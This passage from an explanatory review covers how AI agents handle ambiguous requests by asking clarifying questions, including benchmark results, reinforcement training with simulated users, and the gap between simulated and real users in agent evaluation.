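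Wang, Kwok and colleagues tested some newer models on 50 of their financial questions. Claude Sonnet 5 got 44% right when it could ask and 46% when it could only search. GPT-5.6 got 30% and 36%, and Kimi K3 got 34% and 38%. These gaps are only one to three questions each, so being able to ask made no clear difference.

Some of the reluctance to ask is deliberate. In its web and mobile apps, Anthropic instructs Claude Opus 4.5 to do its best with an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. Anthropic's *System Prompts* states that such instructions don't apply to the API developers use to build agents, so this one can't explain the results of experiments run through the API.

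Companies also publish test results in the system cards for new models, but these results don't always concern unclear requests. For example, Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model raises concerns about a request's end goal earlier than previous models did. This finding is about potentially harmful requests, where the model has to decide whether to help at all. None of the experiments above tested the flagship models that the leading companies released in November 2026, so how well those models handle unclear requests remains an open question.

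### Training on simulated conversations

A model can practise asking by talking to a simulated user thousands of times. After each conversation, a program scores the result, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B this way on shopping. When they evaluate a model, they use the score

R = 1.5r − 0.02T

where r runs from 0 to 1 according to how high the right product ranked at the end, and T is the number of turns. With these weights, an extra question pays for itself if it moves the product up even one place among the 15. Training used the same formula with different weights.

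On new shopping tasks with vague requests, training raised the share of cases in which the model recovered the user's goal from 15.2% to 23.6%. Imitating good examples without practice conversations raised it to 19.6%. Training had a larger effect on misplaced confidence, reducing the share of cases in which the model was wrong but confident from 53.0% to 18.8%. The share in which it was wrong but unsure rose from 32.0% to 57.5%. An agent that detects its own uncertainty can ask another question or warn the user.

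The improvement may not carry over to clearer requests. On the five products that people had worked on, the trained model scored 27.5%, compared with 26.6% for the untrained model. Dai and colleagues trained only one small model on one kind of task, so larger models might gain more or less.

Rewarding a good outcome doesn't show which of the model's questions helped, so Li, Wu and Meng (2026) use two rewards in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* One, like the reward for Deng and colleagues' clarifier, measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. The other comes at the end and depends on whether the request was ambiguous, so it teaches the model when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng found prompting insufficient because the models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

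Training can also change how often a model asks for clarification, but that change does not show that the model's work improves. Wang, Kwok and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to ask about the right kind of ambiguity. After training, it asked in every case, up from 55%, and asked about the right thing in 69% of cases, up from 25%. The researchers do not rely on the model's accuracy figures, because information about the answers had leaked into the accuracy test.

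### How closely simulated users resemble people

Researchers use simulated users because they are cheap and always available, and can repeat the same conversation with every agent. But a language model playing a customer usually has a precise goal and answers politely, while real customers may be unsure what they want or answer rudely.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in τ-Bench and compared them with 31 simulators. They looked at how each wrote, gave out information, dealt with uncertainty and reacted to mistakes, and at task results and ratings of the agent. On a combined scale from 0 to 100 for how closely they matched people, separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

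The simulators gave complete information early and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. Stronger models did not reliably make better simulators, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) raises similar concerns about results that depend on which model plays the user, though it tested only one agent, GPT-4o, on the same benchmark.

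Restricting what a user simulator may reveal makes its behaviour more consistent. Dutta and colleagues limited theirs to a fixed list of preferences, and GPT-5.4 scored about 62% whether GPT-5 or the much weaker Phi-4 simulated the user. With an ordinary simulator, its score fell from 63% with GPT-5 to 45% with Phi-4. The consistency is useful for comparing agents, but a simulator that can only state listed preferences is even less like a real user.

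Dai and colleagues checked their simulator by replacing it with people. Three agents recovered 40.9% of tasks from people and 42.0% from the simulator, which suggests the simulator is a reasonable substitute for people on the clearer requests. But the people were describing tasks they had already completed, so the check could not cover the vaguest requests in the experiment, which come from users who don't yet know what they want.

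Checks like these can also miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke a simulator in ten ways, for example by changing its goal or having it approve broken work. Evaluation methods from four earlier studies detected between zero and six of the ten faults. None detected when the simulated user favoured one agent over the others, which would distort any ranking. The researchers' own method caught all ten, but they designed it after seeing where the others failed.

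### Artificial gaps and a single correct answer

Unlike a program that deletes facts, people usually omit what seems obvious to them, and an agent with access to their earlier messages or files could often work it out. Pu and colleagues deleted facts that agents would find critical and hard to guess, which makes their tasks harder than an average incomplete request. However, their simulated user always had the missing fact ready, while real users may not know it or may change their minds.

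The experiments also contain a far higher share of unclear requests than an agent is likely to meet. All of the questions in *FinInteract* are ambiguous, as are six of the seven versions of each task in *AM-Bench*. By comparison, about a quarter of the commercial conversations that Zhang and colleagues examined showed a mismatch between what the user said and what they meant. The failure rates above therefore apply to unclear requests, not to all requests.

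Nearly all of these experiments accept only one result. The person who needed "something to keep him busy" might have been happy with several of the 15 toys, but only one counted as correct. This makes agents look worse than they would to a flexible user. A correct result can also hide poor service, because an agent may ask ten irritating questions before reaching it. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found little relation between τ-Bench's automatic check of the final result and how people rated the agent's work.
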